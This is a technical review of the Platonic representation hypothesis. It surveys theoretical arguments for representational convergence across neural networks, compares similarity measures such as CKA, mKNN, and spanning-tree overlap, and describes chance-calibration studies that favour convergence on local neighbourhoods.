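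Capacity is another reason to expect convergence. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best one. The argument assumes that a single best representation exists and that different training objectives share it. Huh and colleagues recognise that a larger network also has more ways to compute the same function.

They answer this with a bias towards simple functions, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. But choosing a simple function doesn't settle how a network represents it. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks and found that they can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar ones. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. A preference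 for robust weights might therefore constrain the representation in a way that a preference for simple functions can't. Even then, the favoured representation need not be the one that best reflects the world.

### Which pairs a network learns from

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, replace the contrastive learner with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to give the two members of a positive pair similar vectors. To stop it from giving every input the same vector, they require each dimension of the vectors to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others.

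Separately trained JEPAs provably arrive at the same representation, up to a rotation, if observations are one-to-one, every modality uses the same pairs of events, and the best solution is unique up to rotation. If the modalities use different pairs, the mismatch between their representations has an upper limit that depends on how much the pairs differ.

If a JEPA in the weather example outputs a single number and learns from neighbouring hours, its one best solution is to output +1 for drizzle and downpour and −1 for sunshine, or the reverse. The webcam network and the original diary network would both find it.

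Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, pointed out that uniqueness fails if both members of every pair show the same event, like two captions of one picture. The two members then agree perfectly whatever number the network assigns to each event. Two networks could therefore both reach perfect solutions with uncorrelated outputs, for example if one output 1, 1 and −1 for drizzle, downpour and sunshine, and the other output 1.41, −1.41 and 0.

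The objection seems right. The theorem requires pairs that link different events, as neighbouring hours do. Real captions link different pictures, because one caption can fit several, but then observations are no longer one-to-one with events. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that captions depart from their assumptions in this way.

In their experiments, they trained text networks on the texts of web images, either with pairs of texts about the same scene or by predicting the next token. Next-token prediction needed 900 million training samples to align with an image network as well as the paired method did after 21.6 million. The choice of pairs matters in practice, though the theorem doesn't fully explain why.

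### Equal and nearly equal predictions

Another line of theory asks how much a network's predictions reveal about its representation. Many networks compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token, from the inner product of two vectors:

p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the last-layer vector for the input and g(y) is a learned vector for the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks always give the same probabilities, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

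The proof is short. Let f′ and g′ belong to the second network. Divide the probability of y by that of some fixed output y₀, and take the logarithm. Since the probabilities are equal,

f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If the vectors have M dimensions, then M outputs whose differences in brackets are linearly independent in both networks give M linear equations. Solving them gives f′(x) = A f(x), with the same matrix A for every input. The networks need at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have this many, since even the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors.

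This theorem assumes much less about the world than the PMI derivation, but also predicts less. It covers only the last layer, and only networks with the same inputs and outputs, so it doesn't apply to an image network and a text network. An invertible linear map can also change which items are nearest neighbours.

In practice, two networks never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. It measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are equal. In the paper's construction, one network represents the inputs as clusters, each near the vector for its label, and a second network arranges the same clusters in a different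 order. Making the label vectors longer makes both networks more confident of the right label. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the similarity of the representations stayed at about 0.001, on a scale where 1 means equal up to a linear map.

This is because a confident network gives almost all the probability to one label. The other labels' tiny probabilities hardly affect the divergence, but their logarithms determine where the vectors lie.

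Nielsen and colleagues got a similar result when they trained the same image classifier twice. In one run, the representations of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in the other, between those of automobiles and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. This is a mild version of the problem, because the networks had to fit all ten classes into two dimensions and their predictions were not especially close.

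Nielsen and colleagues also proved that if two networks are close enough by another measure, their representations must be similar up to a linear map. This measure compares the logarithms of the networks' probabilities, including those of very unlikely labels. Their image classifiers were too far apart for the theorem to apply. On small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations, which gives the capacity argument some support.

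### Machines that behave almost identically

Rare cases also matter for Cifuentes's finding that the smallest linear and predictive machines keep their structure when their behaviour changes slightly. The states of a predictive machine contain no information about the future that isn't already in its history.

Without such a restriction, hidden states can contain information that the outputs have not yet revealed. Suppose one machine tosses a coin, stores the result and reveals it a step later, while another tosses the coin only when it reveals the result. No observer can tell them apart, but before the result appears, the first machine has separate states for heads and tails, while the second has a single undecided state. No homomorphism from one to the other preserves what happens next, and there is no third machine to which both can be reduced. For one simple process, Cifuentes proved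 that no common machine exists even if the probabilities at each step may be off by almost one half.

A linear machine's behaviour can be written as a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible future. Each entry is the probability of seeing that history followed by that future. The states of the smallest linear machine with this behaviour correspond to the rows. A small change in behaviour changes every entry slightly, so each new row lies close to the old one.

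The smallest predictive machine instead has one state for each group of histories that lead to the same possible futures with the same probabilities. A single rare history can greatly change its structure. Cifuentes constructed pairs of processes whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little, yet every map between their machines is wrong by at least one half at some step. The structure is stable only if the two processes' futures have similar probabilities after every possible history, however unlikely. Training a network on text doesn't guarantee this, because common histories dominate the average error.

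A transformer computes its activations from the text so far, so they can't contain random information unrelated to that text. But it may keep much more of the text than it needs, as language models seem to do when they track the state of a hidden Markov model. The theorems therefore support convergence only if networks contain something close to the smallest machine.

### A proof for deep linear networks

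*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) examines why training reaches some solutions rather than others that work equally well. It explains a theorem, which first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), about networks made of a chain of trainable weight matrices with no non-linear steps. The chain sits between two fixed invertible matrices that stand in for the rest of a larger network.

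Such a network has infinitely many equally good solutions. Multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by the inverse of that matrix changes the representation between them but not the output. For most pairs of these solutions, the two networks' representations are not aligned.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights after small random batches of examples. The noise from this sampling acts like a penalty on large gradients and favours one representation among the equivalent ones. Ziyin and Chuang prove that when two networks reach the best solution under this penalty, every layer of one matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scaling, even if the networks have different depths and receive differently transformed inputs. The three pressures do not cause this convergence, because all the competing solutions compute the same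 function with the same capacity.

Six changes break the result:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, spreads the work of undoing the input's transformation across the layers, so the hidden layers keep traces of the input format.
- Without noise, training preserves certain differences between layers from the random starting point.
- Applying different transformations to the two networks' target outputs changes their representations.
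- Training can stall at a saddle point, a flat spot where the network has learned only part of the task.
- One network's inputs may contain features that the other's lack.
- The loss around the aligned solution may be so steep that training with finite steps can't settle there.

Weight decay is an awkward item on this list because Huh and colleagues name it as one source of the simplicity that should make networks converge. The condition on target outputs is at least as restrictive, since both networks in the theorem learn to produce the same targets, whereas an image network and a language model usually learn to predict quite different things. The proof shows that ordinary training noise can produce perfect alignment, but its conditions are far from those under which people compare real networks, and real networks don't have the same representation in every layer.

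### Languages that share part of a grammar

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to explain why a language model's representations of a sentence and its translation are most similar in the middle layers. They invented pairs of languages in which every sentence starts as one abstract symbol. Each symbol splits into two, and after four rounds of splitting there are 16 words. The two languages share the upper levels of the grammar, but the lower levels have different rules and symbols, so the languages have no words in common.

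The best way to predict the next word is to infer the abstract symbols behind the words so far, level by level, and then work back down to the next word. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, the early and late layers deal with one particular language, and the middle layers contain the symbols that languages share. The similarity between a network's representations of two languages should therefore peak in the middle layers, but remain imperfect because the language-specific details are still needed to predict the next word.

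Eight-layer transformers behaved this way. The peak was higher when the languages shared more levels, and it appeared only when the training set was large enough for the network to learn some of the shared rules. Two networks, each trained on only one of the languages, showed the same pattern. Overlapping text can't explain that, so this is a clear case of networks becoming similar because their data share a hidden structure.

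Two sets of vectors can have similar neighbourhoods without using the same directions. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear probe to read an abstract symbol from a network's vectors for one language, then applied it to the same network's vectors for a second language. The probe worked on the second language only if the network's training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. Without such sentences, more data made little difference. The fewer mixed sentences there were, the more data the network needed, roughly in inverse proportion.

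Each layer of a real language model passes on much of what it received, including language-specific details. The theory therefore also predicts that removing whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer should make the shared content a larger part of what remains. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this removal made the representations of English sentences more similar to those of their Romanian or Polish translations in most layers. This result supports the theory better than the peak in the middle layers, which researchers already knew about. However, the test compared languages within a single model, and Doshi and colleagues have not yet tried it on pictures and captions.

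## Choosing a measure of agreement between two models

The theories of convergence predict different kinds of agreement. In the idealised world of Huh and colleagues, an image network and a text network end up with the same distances between items, whereas the theorem about equal predictions implies only that two representations match up to an invertible linear map. The measures researchers use on real networks also depend on different relations among the items, so two networks can look identical on one measure and clearly different on another.

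### Five items in two models

Suppose two models each place five items on a line:

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Both models put the items in the same order. In model A, each gap is twice the one before it (1, 2, 4, 8), while in model B the gaps hardly grow (1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3).

For models with more dimensions, let X and Y be the two models' tables of activations. Each table has one row per item, with the same items in the same order, but the tables may have different numbers of columns. We subtract each column's average from its entries.

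### Measures that use all the distances

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two kernels K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, if we treat each table as one long vector. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either representation doesn't change it. It is 1 only when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, so a score of 1 shows that the two representations are isometric up to overall size. For one-dimensional models, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions, which is 0.90 for A and B.

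Scores below 1 are harder to interpret, because the directions with the most variance dominate them. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA in effect compares every principal component of one network with every principal component of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two variances. They also found that two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shared only about ten of the 64 dimensions in the layer before the output.

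CKA also depends on how often a network repeats a feature. Suppose two networks compute the same two uncorrelated features, with one neuron for each, so that CKA is 1. If one network instead has ten copies of one neuron, CKA falls to 0.77, although both networks still contain the same information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can stay well below 1 even when two networks compute the same function from the same essential features, and recommends removing such differences before comparing. The extra copies stretch distances along one feature, so they matter to the claim that two networks have the same distances, but not to the weaker claim that they contain the same features.

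Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two lists. A perfect Pearson correlation means that the distances in one model equal a positive multiple of the distances in the other, plus a constant. A perfect Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, means that the distances come in the same order in both models. Models A and B score 0.83 with Pearson and 0.88 with Spearman. The Spearman score is below 1 because S is farther from T than P is from R in model A, but closer in model B.

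CKA and RSA compare models over pairs of items, most of which are far apart. For example, 1,024 items form 523,776 pairs, and at most 2 per cent of these join an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Two models could therefore disagree about most neighbours and still get high scores.

### Measures that fit a map first

The Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures what is left over:

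d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

A Procrustes distance of 0 means the two representations are isometric. If the tester first rescales both tables to size 1, it means only that they have the same shape. Models A and B are then 0.32 apart, and the largest possible distance is 1.41. Klabunde and colleagues note that the Procrustes distance, unlike CKA, is a true metric, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. This helps when mapping dozens of models. High-variance directions dominate the Procrustes distance too.

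Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows far more freedom, because applying an invertible linear map to X or Y doesn't change the score. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the sums already found. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. A perfect score shows that one representation is a linear function of the other, but the distances between points may still differ. If one table has more columns, it may also contain information that the other lacks. The correlation for A and B is 0.95.

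*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a measure should disregard all invertible linear maps, since batch normalisation, a common step in image networks, applies one and changes how the network behaves. CCA, which disregards these maps, would also normally give a perfect score if 1,024 captions were used to compare a language model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers with any other model, because a linear fit with fewer items than dimensions can normally match the data exactly.

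Two variants are meant to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the total. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations whose directions account for more of one model's representation, so the score can change if the two models are swapped.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. The layer picked using CKA was correct 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA. But all the measures passed the test on transformers, where one version of CCA was among the best.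 These results are good evidence that CKA can be used to match corresponding layers, but a few dominant directions in the representations might be enough to match them.

### Neighbours and trees

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses only which items are closest. If N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in model A, and N_B(i) the same for model B, then

mKNN = (1/nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

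where n is the number of items and the bars count the members of a set. A perfect score establishes an isomorphism for the relation "is among the k nearest neighbours of". The five items score 1 at k = 1, because every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models. At k = 2 they score 0.8. The two nearest neighbours of R are P and Q in model A but Q and S in model B, and those of S are Q and R in model A but R and T in model B. These two items each keep one neighbour out of two, and the other three keep both.

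mKNN doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours within a set or on anything farther away. If the items form clusters of more than k items each, moving whole clusters around doesn't change the score, as long as they stay well apart. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined instead of by k. Two sets of ten neighbours that share two items score 0.2 on mKNN but 0.11 on this version, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

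Spanning-tree overlap comes from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026). A minimum spanning tree links all the items with the smallest total length. You can build one by adding links from shortest to longest and skipping any that would close a loop. For n items, each tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that the two models' trees have in common. Both A and B give the chain P–Q–R–S–T, so their overlap is 1.

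You and colleagues also made stricter versions of mKNN and tree overlap, in which each shared neighbour or link counts for

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

instead of 1. Here d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. The smaller τ is, the more closely the lengths must agree. For models A and B, the tree overlap of 1 drops to 0.56 at τ = 1 and to 0.07 at τ = 0.1.

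They present tree overlap as the global counterpart of mKNN, because the tree connects the whole set of items. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these make up at least half of its links. In 136 pairings of an image model with a language model, they made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared. Unsurprisingly, then, tree overlap and mKNN, both corrected for chance, had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairings that You and colleagues studied.

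Matches among the remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, would be better evidence of global structure. Shi and colleagues found that these links matched more often than chance in at least 93 per cent of their pairings. Image and language models therefore seem to share some structure beyond nearest neighbours, but it contributes little to the tree score.

### Which kinds of agreement imply which

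Shi and colleagues order these comparisons by strength. They define a criterion as a test that accepts two models if some relation among the items agrees closely enough between them. Criterion S is stronger than criterion W if W accepts every pair of models that S accepts. When the agreement must be exact, S is stronger if the relation it tests determines the relation W tests. For example, the distances between items determine the order of those distances. That order determines how the other items rank by distance from any given item, and this ranking determines the item's k nearest neighbours, but none of these steps can be reversed.

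The table runs from the strongest relation to the weakest, except that neighbour sets and trees are on separate branches.

| Relation that must agree | Measure | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Procrustes distance without rescaling | Not 0 |
| All distances, up to a common factor | CKA; Procrustes distance after rescaling | 0.90; 0.32 (0 is perfect) |
| All distances, up to a factor and a constant | RSA with Pearson correlation | 0.83 |
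| The order of all distances | RSA with Spearman correlation | 0.88 |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours (first branch) | mKNN at k = 2 | 0.8 |
| The links of the spanning tree (second branch) | Spanning-tree overlap | 1 |
| Each item's single nearest neighbour (below the order of distances on both branches) | mKNN at k = 1 | 1 |

Some items have a different pair of nearest neighbours in A than in B, so the two models can't agree perfectly on any relation that determines those pairs. CCA doesn't fit into the table because stretching a representation along one direction can change the nearest neighbours while CCA stays at 1. Also, each item's single nearest neighbour is the same in A and B, although their CCA score is below 1.

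Neighbour sets and trees are on separate branches because they depend on different comparisons. Finding an item's neighbours requires comparing only distances from that item, while building a tree also requires comparing distances between pairs that have no item in common. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four points near the corners of a rectangle. The two short sides are about 1 long and the top side is 2. The bottom side is 2.1 in the first model and 1.9 in the second. Each corner's distances to the other three are in the same order in both models, so all the neighbour sets agree. But the tree consists of the two short sides and the shorter of the two long ones, which is the top in the first model and the bottom in the second. Models A and B, by contrast, have the same tree but different neighbours at k = 2.

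The criteria form a lattice, so any two of them have a weakest criterion that is stronger than both. For neighbour sets and trees, that criterion requires the two models to agree on both.

The order of strength holds for perfect agreement but can mislead when scores are merely high. For example, suppose one model places six items at 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and another swaps the positions of the second and third items and of the fifth and sixth. No item keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN at k = 1 is 0, but CKA is 0.999. Conversely, Shi and colleagues proved that CKA can be close to 0 even when two models agree on the order of every distance, if one model's distances are a suitably curved function of the other's.

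Such a curve explains little of why image and language models agree on neighbours more clearly than on distances. Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's for their 136 pairings. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a straight line typically explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy. A curve would have explained all of it if the two models had agreed on the order of all distances. Real image and language models therefore differ in more than the scale on which they measure distance.

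The Platonic representation hypothesis makes its claim at the top of this order, since the idealised networks behind it agree on all distances. Its main evidence is mKNN, which is near the bottom. The hypothesis predicts agreement on neighbours, so a complete failure to find it would have counted heavily against the claim. But many pairs of models that share neighbours differ in their distances, so a rise in mKNN can't show that the distances are also converging.

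### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained on tasks such as classifying images, filling in hidden patches or matching images with captions. The other 61 were ResNets, an older design. One had random weights, and the rest were trained on various collections of real and synthetic images.

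"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured the capability of 78 vision models by training linear classifiers on each model's representations for the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. The paper then computed mKNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365 and averaged it within groups of models that solved similar numbers of tasks. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weak models varied widely. The capable models may also have had more similar designs and training images, and this comparison does not separate the effects of those similarities from the effect of ability.

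In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair of models, they found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The researchers measured each one's skill by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text.

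The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models. The highest scores came from CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with captions, and they fell after further training on image classification. CLIP learned from text, so its scores are weak evidence that separate kinds of data lead to the same structure. Models that learned from images alone, such as DINOv2, are a better test, and they showed the same trend.

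Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between a model's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. They then used a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are near neighbours in both models, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. Counting only near neighbours is a reasonable way to find out where models agree, but it means the experiment gives little evidence that they agree on distances in general.

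Other choices affected the result as well:

- They averaged each language model's vectors over all the tokens of a caption. Using only the last token gave no strong sign of alignment.
- They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.
- They clipped unusually large activations before measuring distances, because transformers tend to have a few extreme values.

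Clipping can reverse the trend. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the BLOOMZ family, using the middle layers and subtracting the score expected by chance. The rank correlation between mKNN and language model size was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. For CKA, the corresponding correlations were 0.70 and −1.00. This is one family at one depth, but a trend that changes direction with a preprocessing step is weak evidence about the models.

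The test with shortened captions showed that fuller captions align better with images, so some of the disagreement in the Wikipedia experiment may also come from captions that leave out much of what the picture shows.

Huh and colleagues also tested whether language models with higher alignment do better on other tasks. They added newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and measured how well each aligned with DINOv2. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, again rose roughly linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low until alignment was fairly high and then rose sharply. One would expect results like these if models are approaching an accurate picture of reality, but the correlation does not show that alignment itself helps, because larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything.

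### Whether 0.16 is high

The highest mKNN score between an image model and a language model in the Wikipedia experiment was about 0.16, out of a possible 1. This means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Random pairing would give about 0.1 shared neighbours for any one pair of layers, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with the rest being noise, or poor alignment, with major differences still to explain.

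The maximum mKNN between an image model and a language model may be below 1. Training the same image network twice, from different random starting points, gives two models that don't agree on all neighbours. Shi and colleagues proved that, at fixed layers, the expected mKNN between an image model and a language model can't be higher than the geometric mean of two numbers: the expected mKNN between two independent training runs of the image model, and the same for the language model. If these were 0.5 and 0.32, the limit would be 0.4, and a score of 0.16 would be two fifths of that. If both were 0.9, the limit would be 0.9, and the same score would be far below it. Developers usually train a large model only once, so the limit is hard to measure for many of these pairs.

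## Correcting for chance and seeing what survives

Two unrelated models still score above zero on most measures of agreement. Chance explains little of the neighbour score of 0.16 between an image model and a language model, because it would give only about 0.01. But unrelated representations can easily score 0.5 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), and their score tends to rise with the size of the models. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that larger models agree more, so a measure that rises with size for other reasons can produce false evidence for it.

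Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced the problem to the width and depth of models and devised a correction. When they applied it to Huh and colleagues' experiment, the rise in neighbour agreement remained, but much of the rise in CKA disappeared. Two later papers dispute what this implies.

### How width raises the score

Suppose two tables X and Y hold independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each table has n rows, one per item. X has d_x columns and Y has d_y. Because the numbers are independent, the true covariance between any column of X and any column of Y is 0. The covariance measured on n items comes out slightly above or below 0, and its square averages 1/(n − 1).

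The numerator of CKA is proportional to the sum of these squares, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. With d_x·d_y pairs of columns, the expected sum is

E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1),

where C is the table of covariances. CKA then divides by the corresponding quantities for each table with itself. If both tables have d columns of normally distributed numbers, the result is about d/(n + d), which is close to d/n when items far outnumber dimensions. With 1,024 items, unrelated representations score about 0.11 in 128 dimensions, 0.50 in 1,024 and 0.80 in 4,096.

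Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so their kernel has almost the same number all along the diagonal and numbers close to zero everywhere else. Any two such kernels look alike, but only because no item in either is especially similar to any other.

Scores are also inflated for models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues proved this for two representations that share a fixed proportion of their variance. If they share half, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited items, but with a fixed number of items it approaches 1 as the representations get wider. With 1,024 items and 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 0.85, only slightly higher than the 0.80 for unrelated representations.

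Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the number of dimensions overstates the effect. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of re-pairing the items of two models:

√(D_A·D_B) / (n − 1).

Here D is a model's effective dimension, which is the square of its total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along its principal components. D is 10 if a representation varies equally in ten directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. With 1,024 items and effective dimensions of 100 and 400, the CKA expected by chance is 0.20, however wide the two models are.

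Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) has a much lower chance level. If two models' neighbourhoods are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1) whatever the models' widths, or 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also stayed near zero in simulations by Gröger and colleagues, because chance correlations between distances are negative about as often as they are positive.

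### How depth raises it

Huh and colleagues kept the highest score over all pairs of layers, because nobody knows beforehand which layer of an image model should correspond to which layer of a language model. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means keeping the best of 768 scores.

If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so their scores aren't independent and the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues proved that the increase is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs. When they filled the layers of two imaginary models with random numbers, the highest CKA between them was larger with 128 layers per model than with two. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper,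 and width and depth each raise their scores.

### Calibration by re-pairing the items

The correction estimates what chance would produce with the same models, the same items and the same search over layers:

1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Re-pair the items at random, so that each picture gets some other picture's caption. Use the same re-pairing for every layer of the language model.
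3. Recompute all the layer scores and take the highest again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort these chance scores together with the real one. The threshold c is the value 95 per cent of the way up the list, which with 200 re-pairings is the 191st of 201.
6. Rescale the real score to (score − c) / (1 − c), or to 0 if it lies below c.

A calibrated score of 1 still means perfect agreement. A score of 0 means the real pairing scores no higher than the threshold, which unrelated representations exceed at most 5 per cent of the time.

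Re-pairing leaves each model's representation intact and destroys only the link between pictures and captions. All layers need the same re-pairing because the layers of a real model resemble one another. Separate re-pairings would make their chance scores too independent, and the highest of them would usually be too high. Step 3 is just as important. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result gives a score that still rises with depth, because it is the best of many.

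The guarantee holds only if the items are interchangeable. If the set contained five photographs of each of 200 scenes, for example, the tester would have to re-pair whole scenes rather than individual photographs.

Here is how the arithmetic works out for one image model and two language models, with invented numbers:

| Measure | Language model | Real score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
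| CKA | Smaller | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| CKA | Larger | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| mKNN | Smaller | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| mKNN | Larger | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.15 |

The smaller model's calibrated CKA is (0.55 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. The larger model has a higher CKA, but its threshold is higher by an even larger amount, so its calibrated score is lower. The mKNN threshold is tiny and the same for both models, so calibration barely changes the mKNN scores.

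### The experiment repeated

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. They compared each of 17 image models with each of 12 language models, for a total of 204 pairs. The ratio of dimensions to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. On purely random data, the chance level of CKA would rise from about 0.16 to 0.89 over that range.

They then correlated each measure with the language models' ranking at predicting text. The table includes two variants of CKA. One uses a Gaussian kernel, which defines the similarity of two items as exp(−distance²/2σ²), so similarity falls with distance at a rate set by σ. The other, debiased CKA, uses a formula to remove the agreement expected by chance.

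| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 image models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKA restricted to shared near neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

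Correcting for chance leaves the trend in the neighbour measures almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues say the trend in CKA largely disappears, but that slightly overstates the change for linear CKA, whose correlation falls by about half.

CKA remained above chance after calibration. On both CKA and mKNN, all 204 model pairs agreed significantly more than they did when items were randomly re-paired, most with the smallest p-value that 500 re-pairings allow, about 0.002. Image and language models therefore share some global structure, but the re-test calls into question whether they share more of it as they improve.

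### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Based on this evidence, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. This means the networks become more alike in which items they represent as near each other. The hypothesis is named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations in his *Categories*.

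Models with the same distances between inputs also have the same neighbours, so growing agreement on neighbours is expected whether models are converging on distances or only on neighbours. Only the weaker trend in CKA and similar measures after correcting for chance favours the narrower claim that they converge only on neighbours.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that the distances to neighbours don't match across models. To test this, they used CKA with a Gaussian kernel and a very small σ, so that only very close items count as similar. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and most pairs of models scored no better than chance.

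This is weak evidence about distances. Every vector in this experiment has length 1, so two items can be at most two units apart. At σ = 0.1, items one unit apart have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. The kernel of almost any model is then 1 for each item with itself and close to 0 for every other pair, so the test would show little agreement even between models whose distances matched fairly well. At σ = 0.5, agreement above chance reappeared, rising with model size at first and then levelling off.

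The neighbour result also holds for video. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 captioned videos to compare the same language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a video model fine-tuned to recognise human actions. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with the language models' ability. Neighbour overlap clearly rose with that ability, but only for the two larger video models. With the two smaller ones, a better language model made little difference, as one would expect if the video model were limiting the agreement. Image models given only the middle frame of each video showed the same pattern.

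### Separating scale from distance

You et al. object that switching from mKNN to CKA changes both the scale of the comparison, from local to global, and whether it depends on distances. If the trend survives in mKNN and fades in CKA, models may be converging only at short range. Alternatively, they may be converging at every range, but only on which items belong together and not on the distances between them.

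To tell these apart, You and colleagues used spanning-tree overlap, a global measure that, like mKNN, ignores distances. They applied the same calibration to the same 204 pairs. Every pair shared more tree links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did.

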